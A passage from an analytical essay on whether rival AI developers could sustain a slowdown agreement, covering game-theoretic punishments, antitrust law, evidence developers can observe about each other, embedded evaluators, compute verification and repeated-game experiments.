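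In the paper's example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. The minimum rate is then 1/15, so news can take 15 units of time on average, although a race would end in disaster after an average of one. At that rate, the news arrives before the disaster only about 6 percent of the time. A firm would still take the gamble, because racing forever is worth only 1.2 times its current profit, while a joint stop is worth 10 times. The example therefore shows more about how little a firm gives up when the race is nearly certain to end in disaster than about the speed of news.

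Below the minimum rate, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. Above it, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. They may still stop late, because each would rather stop second. The second firm to stop has developed a little further and was never exposed to a rival that had not yet heard the news. With fast news and these numbers, stopping second is worth about as much as both firms lose by racing on for one average delay, so faster news shortens the time they spend waiting for each other to stop.

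### Doubts about a rival's rationality

So far, each firm is certain that the other is rational and will stop when it learns that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might instead be a "crazy" type that never stops. A company sincerely convinced there is no danger would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

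Rational firms can coordinate in two ways, and faster news affects them in opposite directions.

Two developers can plan to stop racing together on a known date. Each is then tempted to keep racing past that date until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof protects it against a rival irrational enough to keep racing, and it loses little by waiting if news of the rival's conduct arrives quickly. If both developers reason this way, neither stops, so neither gets the proof it is waiting for.

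Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Fast news makes this safer, because a rational rival follows sooner.

Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and the other numbers are the same as in the example.

| Average delay of news | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 | Rational firms can stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium |
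| 0.56 to 2.3 | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, so two rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever |

Shortening the average delay from three units to one would therefore eliminate the only chance of coordination, but shortening it further, to half a unit, would restore some of it.

The recovery is only partial. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever. At this level of trust, the limit is about 50 percent when news of a rival's conduct takes 0.2 units to arrive on average, and about 30 percent even when it arrives instantly. More trust lowers the limit much further. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the limit is below 2 percent even when news takes one unit to arrive.

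The agreement can work with as little as 8 percent trust only because the race is so deadly. With a smaller hazard, the firms would need more trust. The order of events probably holds more generally than the numbers, since any firm that can easily check whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop before checking.

A developer that follows grim trigger can respond to this problem by racing again, which the firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot do. If A keeps racing past the agreed date while it waits for proof, A is in breach, and B can resume racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that when firms can restart, the threat to resume could support stopping even earlier than in their model. So developers that doubt each other would do better to begin with a slowdown they can reverse, and to keep the team and computing power they would need to reverse it.

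## Whether developers would carry out the punishment

A developer that has kept its research team and computing power can race again after a breach, but it may not want to. In the running example, the betrayed developer loses 6 a quarter in a race, which may also bring a disaster closer. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that a race to artificial general intelligence would substantially increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to work. A developer that believed this would hesitate to carry out its threat to race.

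### When racing is the best reply anyway

The punisher's reluctance matters less if the culprit will race regardless, because racing is then the punisher's best reply, as it is under grim trigger.

A shared risk need not deter a betrayed firm from racing as punishment. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so if the betrayed firm has fallen behind, its racing adds no risk until it takes the lead.

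That assumption is doubtful, because two developers racing are probably more dangerous than one. Suppose the extra danger reduces each developer's payoff from a joint race from 4 to 0. If B races, A now gets 1 by restraining and 0 by racing, so A restrains. Game theorists call this game chicken. Grim trigger fails in it, even though a joint race is now worse for both developers.

A short race can still be a credible punishment. Suppose that after a breach both developers race for one quarter and then return to restraint, and that the punishment starts over if either refuses to race. At δ = 0.9, a developer that races gets 0 now and 10 in every later quarter, worth 90 in total. If it refuses, it gets 1 now, 0 next quarter and 10 in every quarter after that, worth 82. It therefore races, although refusing would pay more in that quarter. The threat also deters the breach, because a developer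 that breaches gains 6 immediately but loses 10 the next quarter, which is worth 9 after discounting.

Dilip Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) studied punishments of this kind for cartels, in which a brief price war harsher than ordinary competition is followed by a return to collusion. Economists call this a stick and carrot because the firms can return to collusion only by completing the punishment. For AI developers, the promise of renewed restraint is worth less if the race might end in a disaster from which nobody recovers. A developer that thought this likely could reasonably refuse to race even for one quarter.

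*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) generalised the idea. An optimal penal code assigns each player the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. Any departure by that player, including refusing to help punish someone else, starts it. Abreu proved that these punishments can support every outcome that any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can. Each player's punishment is the same whatever the breach, so developers would not have to agree on a scale of penalties for small and large breaches.

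### How long the race has to last

With the original payoffs, a permanent race is already the worst equilibrium for both developers, so a penal code cannot be harsher, but it can do them much less harm. A developer gains 6 by breaching. If a race starts in the next quarter, that developer loses 5.4 if the race lasts one quarter and 10.3 if it lasts two, so two quarters are enough to deter a breach at δ = 0.9. Measured from the start of the race, each developer loses 11.4 over those two quarters, compared with 60 if the race never ends.

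The race must last longer if the culprit gains more from its breach. The table again uses an assumed value of 100 a quarter for a decisive lead.

| Breach | Quarters of racing needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Seen within a quarter, cannot win the race | 2 |
| Seen within a quarter, 1% chance of a decisive lead | 3 |
| Seen within a quarter, 3% chance | 9 |
| Seen within a quarter, 5% chance | 23 |
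| Seen after four quarters, cannot win the race | 8 |

Short punishments suit breaches that developers discover quickly and that leave no lasting advantage. If a breach has a 5 percent chance of producing a decisive lead, the race that punishes it has to last almost six years to deter it, which leaves each developer nearly as badly off as a permanent race would.

Punishing a breach with a time-limited race also keeps a single false alarm from ending the agreement. But a developer can expect to be forgiven only if it believes its rivals will slow down again. If A and B disagree about when the race began, each may mistake the other's last quarter of punishment for a new breach.

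### Calling off the race

After a breach by B, A and B would both gain by skipping the punishment and returning to restraint immediately. But if B expects A to skip the punishment, the threat no longer deters B from breaching.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) made this objection precise, as did Bernheim and Ray (1989) in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for every player than another it can lead to. Otherwise, players in the worse situation could all gain by behaving as they would in the better one. Grim trigger fails this test because both developers prefer 10 a quarter to 4. The two-quarter race also fails because both would rather skip it.

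A punishment survives renegotiation if the punisher profits from it. Suppose B breaches and must then restrain for one quarter while A races, after which both restrain again. B gets 1 in that quarter and A gets 16.

| Total payoff at δ = 0.9 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint continues | 100 | 100 |
| B is about to do its penance | 106 | 91 |

A would lose 6 by forgiving B, so it has no reason to do so. B still does better to accept the penance than to resist it. If B races instead, it gets 4 for the quarter and then faces the same penance, for a total of 85.9. The punishment also deters the original breach, since B would get a total of 97.9 from breaching, compared with 100 from continued restraint. This requires a δ of at least two thirds, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger.

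Penance also wastes less than joint racing. A quarter of joint racing reduces the developers' combined payoff from 20 to 8, but a quarter of penance reduces it only to 17. They could avoid losing the remaining 3 if B paid A a fine instead. A would accept any fine above 6, and B would pay any fine below 9. But the fine must be at least about 6.7 to deter a breach, so if A bargains weakly and settles for 6, the next breach becomes profitable.

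For AI developers, penance would mean that the culprit stands still while its rivals catch up, much as the leader waits for the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Penance depends heavily on monitoring, because B gains 3 by secretly racing in the quarter when it should stand still, and A has just learned that B cheats. B could also deny the breach, and a developer that thinks itself innocent may well refuse to stand still while a competitor trains at full speed.

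### Punishments other than racing

Companies also exchange things they could withhold. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. Access to models can also be valuable. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members get exclusive access to a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and use it to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure.

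Such benefits can matter even if they are small. At δ = 0.9, permanently losing something worth 0.67 a quarter cancels out the gain from a breach, and restraint can continue in the meantime. But the developer that committed the breach can lose the benefit only once, so a second breach would need a different punishment. If the exchange helped both sides, ending it also hurts A, which may be persuaded to resume it.

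Withholding safety research may also leave the culprit's models more dangerous to everyone, so it would be better to withdraw a commercial benefit.

The threat of public exposure is credible because the accuser loses very little by carrying it out. Its effect depends on how customers, investors, employees and officials respond. A single loss in the following quarter must be worth at least 6.7 to deter a breach, and bad publicity might not hurt a company that much when its newest model is the best available. People may also discount an accusation from a competitor, though they would take one from an embedded evaluator more seriously.

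### Sabotage between states

States can threaten actions that companies cannot lawfully take. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, strike data centres. The paper argues that the major AI powers already face this situation, and it proposes making it more stable, for example by clarifying in advance how a conflict would escalate.

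Sabotage addresses the weakness of racing as a punishment, because it can take away a lead before the lead becomes decisive. With a prize of 100 a quarter and δ = 0.9, restraint held as long as the chance of winning was at most 5.6 percent. If sabotage stops half the attempts that would otherwise succeed, that limit doubles to about 11 percent. A state can also sabotage a project without having a competitive AI industry.

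The main criticism is that the threat needs a clear trigger, which AI development does not provide. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a decisive lead may look like any other. Sabotage has to come before the lead is decisive, so a state must act on a forecast of what its rival is about to achieve. It may be too late if it waits for proof, but by acting sooner it may attack a rival that was keeping the bargain. An attack on a data centre could also start a war, and may delay the project by only a few months.

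A state that expected its rival to win permanent dominance might well risk a war to prevent it, but a threat to risk war over a modest breach of a pacing agreement is hard to believe. Dung allows that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" may have a place alongside cooperation. That seems about right, since the threat suits only the worst breaches.

### Developers outside the bargain

The threat of a race does not deter a developer that is already racing. A developer outside the agreement gains from the others' restraint and loses nothing it was promised if the agreement collapses.

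Outsiders also weaken the bargain among those inside it. Suppose an outsider's progress makes joint restraint worth less to A and B, while their payoffs from a breach and from a race stay at 16 and 4. At δ = 0.9, they keep the bargain only if restraint is worth at least 5.2 a quarter to each. The outsider can therefore reduce each one's payoff from restraint by up to 4.8 a quarter before either breaks the bargain.

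How soon that happens depends partly on how far behind the outsiders are. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their pace, the gap would close in about 14 months. It may take longer if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American ones. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against Chinese attempts to replicate their work.

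China had little reason to feel bound by Amodei's proposal. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

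Amodei would use law to restrain American developers that stay outside an agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. Courts would then enforce restraint in place of the threat of a race.

### The cartel objection

A restraint agreement between AI developers, enforced by punishment, resembles a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit output and retaliate against those who cheat. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare restriction of output outright, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they apply the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

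Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The joint funding agreement is much easier to defend under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected against unsafe work.

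Developers might try to avoid the problem by never making an agreement. American law generally lets a company watch its rivals' public conduct and respond to it independently, which is all grim trigger requires. But restraint in a prisoner's dilemma makes sense only if rivals reciprocate, and such conduct can itself suggest an agreement. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling in which a federal appeals court revived a price-fixing suit against Atlantic City casino hotels. The court gave weight to allegations that the hotels had exchanged non-public data and priced against their independent interests. Developers that sent each other sealed reports about chip orders would invite a similar suit.

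On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his essay and senior figures at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (complaint quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit shows that developers take a legal risk when they make statements that would help them coordinate their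 expectations.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he said the government would not have to join. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the companies did not need an exemption to begin work on safety, and Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. By October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

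Officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering new guidance.

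That precedent covers only part of what a pacing bargain needs. Developers could probably share incident reports and model vulnerabilities under it, but Mondaq places release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to what is forbidden. Guidance also would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts questioned in November opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

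Antitrust law may also unintentionally strengthen the threat of punishment. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that antitrust penalties can help a cartel by discouraging its members from meeting after someone cheats. This makes it harder for them to agree to forgive the cheater, so the threat of a price war becomes more credible. By the same logic, an antitrust waiver that let AI developers talk freely would help them agree on terms and settle false alarms, but it would also help them call off a race started as punishment.

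Critics suspect that the real purpose of pacing is protection from competition. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. *The American Conservative* argues that pacing would let the leading companies cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. It also compares Amodei's plan for checking compliance to the published railroad rates that once kept cartel members from offering secret discounts.

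A safety bargain between developers is comparable to a price-fixing one, because evidence that helps developers enforce the first would help them enforce the second just as well. The payoffs are also the same in both cases, since joint restraint is worth 10 and a race 4 whether the difference comes from avoided disasters or from lower spending and weaker competition.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and that Amodei asked for a waiver covering only conversations about safety, which is much less than permission to fix prices. Lawfare, discussing his January essay, notes that he repeatedly insists that regulation should spare smaller companies behind the frontier. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of protecting incumbents, but it weakens the bargain. The exempt companies remain free to race, and some of them will reach the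 frontier if the leaders slow down for long enough.

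## What developers can observe of each other

A developer has to notice a breach before it can punish it. AI companies already learn a good deal about each other without formal inspection, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders study its internal data and publish their conclusions. The table rates each kind of evidence. M marks entries based on a published measurement or record, and J marks judgements.

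| Evidence | Restraint it bears on | How late it arrives | How often it would mislead | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Deployment | Same day for deployment (M), months late for the training behind it (M) | Rarely about deployment, often about training (J) | Everyone (M) |
| Benchmark results | Capability development | Days after a release (J) | Often: estimates of one developer's pace ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times its old rate (M) | Everyone, for released models (J) |
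| Data-centre power and chips | Training compute | Buildings show before they are in use, chip orders weeks or months later (J) | Seldom about the total, usually about its use (J) | Everyone sees buildings, few see orders (J) |
| Hiring | Capability development | Weeks to months (J) | Often (J) | Mainly the company that loses staff (J) |
| Spending and revenue | All kinds, loosely | A quarter or more (J) | Often (J) | Everyone, once published (J) |
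| Staff disclosures | Any kind | Anything from days to never (J) | Sometimes (J) | One rival or journalist first (J) |
| Outside evaluators | Mostly safety controls, and pace in one case (M) | About a year in that case (M) | Less often than the rest (J) | Everyone sees the conclusions, but not most of the key evidence (M) |

### Releases and benchmarks

A developer's releases are good evidence of whether it is keeping a bargain over deployment, but poor evidence of what it has trained. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models in early November and had finished training the first of them in July. A rival judging Anthropic's progress by its releases would have been at least three months out of date.

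Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but estimating the pace of progress from scores is difficult even with a developer's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, including scores for unreleased models. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

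An outsider would have found the change harder to see. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

If Anthropic had promised its rivals to stay at its old rate, which it had not, METR's assessment would have been fairly strong evidence of a breach, because METR's interval excludes that rate. The evidence would have come about a year after the breach began. At the annual discount factor of 0.63 used earlier, A and B could sustain restraint with a lag that long, but C could not. A developer that exceeded the limit by only 20 percent would probably have escaped notice, and one accused of exceeding it by more could have pointed to the method that gave 1.1.

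### Chips, money and people

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates their power from sources such as satellite images and permits, and power limits how many chips a site can run. But developers with a bargain over training also need to know what each other's chips are doing, and the same chips can serve customers, run safety research or train a new model.

Suppose a developer uses 50 percent of its chips to serve customers, 20 percent for safety research and 30 percent for training. If it moves 15 percentage points from each of the first two uses to training, its training compute doubles, while its total compute and electricity bill hardly change. Customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but a surge in demand would have the same effect.

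The categories also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Much of that computing is spent generating text, as it is when the chips serve customers. A large batch of safety tests can look very similar. Even the training share does not show how much computing went into any one model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that only a minority of that research spending went to the final training runs of released models.

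METR found that AI development at Anthropic had accelerated. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Other developers would not have detected this acceleration even if they could measure Anthropic's training compute perfectly. A developer can therefore speed up while staying within a limit on compute, and such a limit is becoming a worse substitute for a limit on pace.

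Hiring is also an unreliable sign of how fast a developer is moving. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, and the true figure could be much lower. But if even a small part of the gain is real, a developer can speed up considerably without hiring anyone.

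Revenue becomes public sooner than most internal figures, at least through rumours and announcements. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, although both companies were training frontier models. A company that stopped training could keep increasing its sales for some time.

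Employees can reveal what none of these figures show, including a secret training run, but their accounts tend to be partial. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, in talks as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed, and the company said the description did not fit all of its discussions. A rival that acted on the first account just three days later would have relied on partly wrong information.

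Several weak signs can make a strong one if their errors are independent. If two such signs each appear in 10 percent of quarters under restraint and 50 percent after a breach, both appear together in 1 percent and 25 percent respectively, so the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 25. Punishing only when both appear raises the highest average payoff from 8.5 to 9.75, but it also raises the critical discount factor from 0.77 to 0.81.

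However, most of the signs in the table are probably not independent of each other. A developer that honestly discovers a better training method will have surprising benchmark scores, rising revenue and a reason to order more chips, so the three signs together provide little more evidence than one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to a developer's records could tell a better method from a larger training run. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes work on testing models and their safeguards, and concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according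 to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture also has a commercial arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

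On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which says it takes no payment from AI companies. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic withholds user data, legal matters and details of model architecture from them. Anthropic can ask for redactions within agreed categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival would need exactly this information to check restraint.

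The October dispute about publication matters a great deal for restraint, because rivals learn nothing from an evaluator that sees a breach but may not report it. If the evaluator publishes, everyone learns of the breach at once and knows that the others have too, which private rumours cannot achieve. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

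Reuters also reported talk of preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also mean that no evaluator could compare two developers directly. (Accenture's agreement is non-exclusive, and Anthropic expects it to work with other developers.)

METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace is the best available test of what access can achieve. It was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme and began earlier. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied data including training compute and headcount. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

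Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reason is fair, because publishing ways to speed up AI development would work against an agreement to slow it. But the redactions leave rivals relying on METR's word.

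METR's account is still more reliable than the developer's own. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and judged that the public one understated the acceleration.

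Evaluators can also see too little or report too gently. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, although 20 are often necessary according to the standard it follows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has some reason to interpret unclear evidence in the developer's favor, so a breach is less likely to produce a warning.

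### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method.

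The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies are to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

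None of this verifies restraint in compute or pace. Under the accord, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A developer could double its training compute every month and still pass that audit if its safeguards kept working. The accord also sets no limit on speed for an auditor to check.

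The same is true of most embedded evaluation so far. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it said it would continue to train and release frontier models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The arrangements could still be useful to a later pacing agreement, since an auditor who already has access to a developer's offices could be asked to check compliance with it. The developers would first have to agree on a limit and let the auditor report whether each had kept to it.

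### Technical ways to check compute

Researchers have proposed more direct checks, mostly for agreements between states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think verification will eventually be feasible, after much more research.

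Most of this work would improve accuracy. A developer might declare that a cluster is only serving customers and let a device record samples of its work. An inspector then reruns some of the samples on trusted machines to see whether the declared model produces the recorded results. This is harder because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question due to harmless numerical noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by fixing the random numbers used to choose each word and comparing the output with that of a trusted copy, so that harmless noise can explain only small deviations.

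If 5 percent of a developer's declared work is really something else, an inspector who reruns 100 random samples of it has a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one false sample. But sampling covers only the chips the developer has declared, and a developer planning a breach will use the route with the weakest checks.

Suppose false alarms occur in 1 percent of quarters, and inspectors detect 95 percent of breaches on declared chips but only 20 percent on undeclared ones. Grim trigger would need a discount factor of at least 0.52 if all chips were declared, but at least 0.85 if a developer could find enough undeclared chips for a breach. Once the checks on declared chips are good, better records of who owns every chip will do more for restraint than improving the checks further.

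A monitor on the chips could also report a training run within days, whereas rivals may now learn of it only when the model is released. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, that could enforce a limit on training as well as report on it, so the breaches it prevented would need no punishment. But chips already in data centres lack such a processor, so for some years the limit would cover only part of the industry's compute.

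Common knowledge depends more on who receives the device's reports than on the device itself. Even a perfect monitor does not help a rival if it reports only to the developer's own board. Petrie and colleagues want their design to be open source so that all parties could inspect the mechanism they rely on. The device could disclose whether a developer stayed within a limit without revealing the model or the data. The developers would also need to receive the result at the same time, because otherwise the first to hear of a breach would again face the problem of the private warning.

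### When information makes a race more dangerous

More information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

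A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The parameter e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, so it stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

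If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose μ/(2e), again up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses c/(1 + e) in the cases below. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both | 42% | 42% |

In both cases, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because a team that does not know how close the race is has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. There is an exception in the second column, where learning the rival's capability reduces the danger for teams that already know their own, because a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be careful without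 much risk of losing.

Knowledge of compliance differs from knowledge of capability because compliance is a choice. In this model, a team can use information about capability to judge how much safety it must give up to win, but the teams choose their level of safety only once, so none can respond to another's choice. When developers make repeated decisions, rivals who see evidence of a breach can respond in their next one, and that prospect gives a developer a reason not to breach.

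Capability information can still damage a repeated bargain. With a decisive lead worth 100 a quarter and δ = 0.9, restraint survived if a developer racing alone for a quarter had at most a 5.6 percent chance of winning that lead. Suppose the chance is 2 percent in nine quarters out of ten and 10 percent in the other. A developer that can't tell which quarter it is in sees an average chance of 2.8 percent and restrains itself. If published benchmarks reveal when the chance is 10 percent, the developer races in that quarter.

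Ideally, developers would learn whether their rivals had kept the agreement but very little about how capable those rivals were. Today they mostly learn about capability and not compliance. Anthropic's competitors learned from METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, which may well make them hurry. METR could not have reported whether Anthropic was complying, because no agreement existed. An evaluator that reported only whether each developer had stayed within an agreed limit would reveal less about capability, though rivals could still compare each other's products on the day of release.

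## Experiments on repeated cooperation and simulated AI races

Laboratory subjects usually know exactly what their partner did, what the payoffs are, and how likely another round is. AI developers lack this information, so if cooperation is fragile in the laboratory, it will probably be more fragile between developers.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In a typical experiment, two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma for money on networked computers. After each round, the computer ends the game with a fixed probability that both players know. A 75 percent chance of another round serves as a discount factor of 0.75. A series of rounds with the same partner is called a match, and after each match, subjects start again with a new partner.

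Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 studies, some of which also included games of a single round. Altogether, 2,415 subjects made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. (Most of the subjects came from the two economists' own experiments, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.) Their regressions predict how likely a subject is to cooperate in the first round of a match. Putting the payoffs of the running example into them gives these rates:

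| Chance of another round (δ) | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 56% | 64% |
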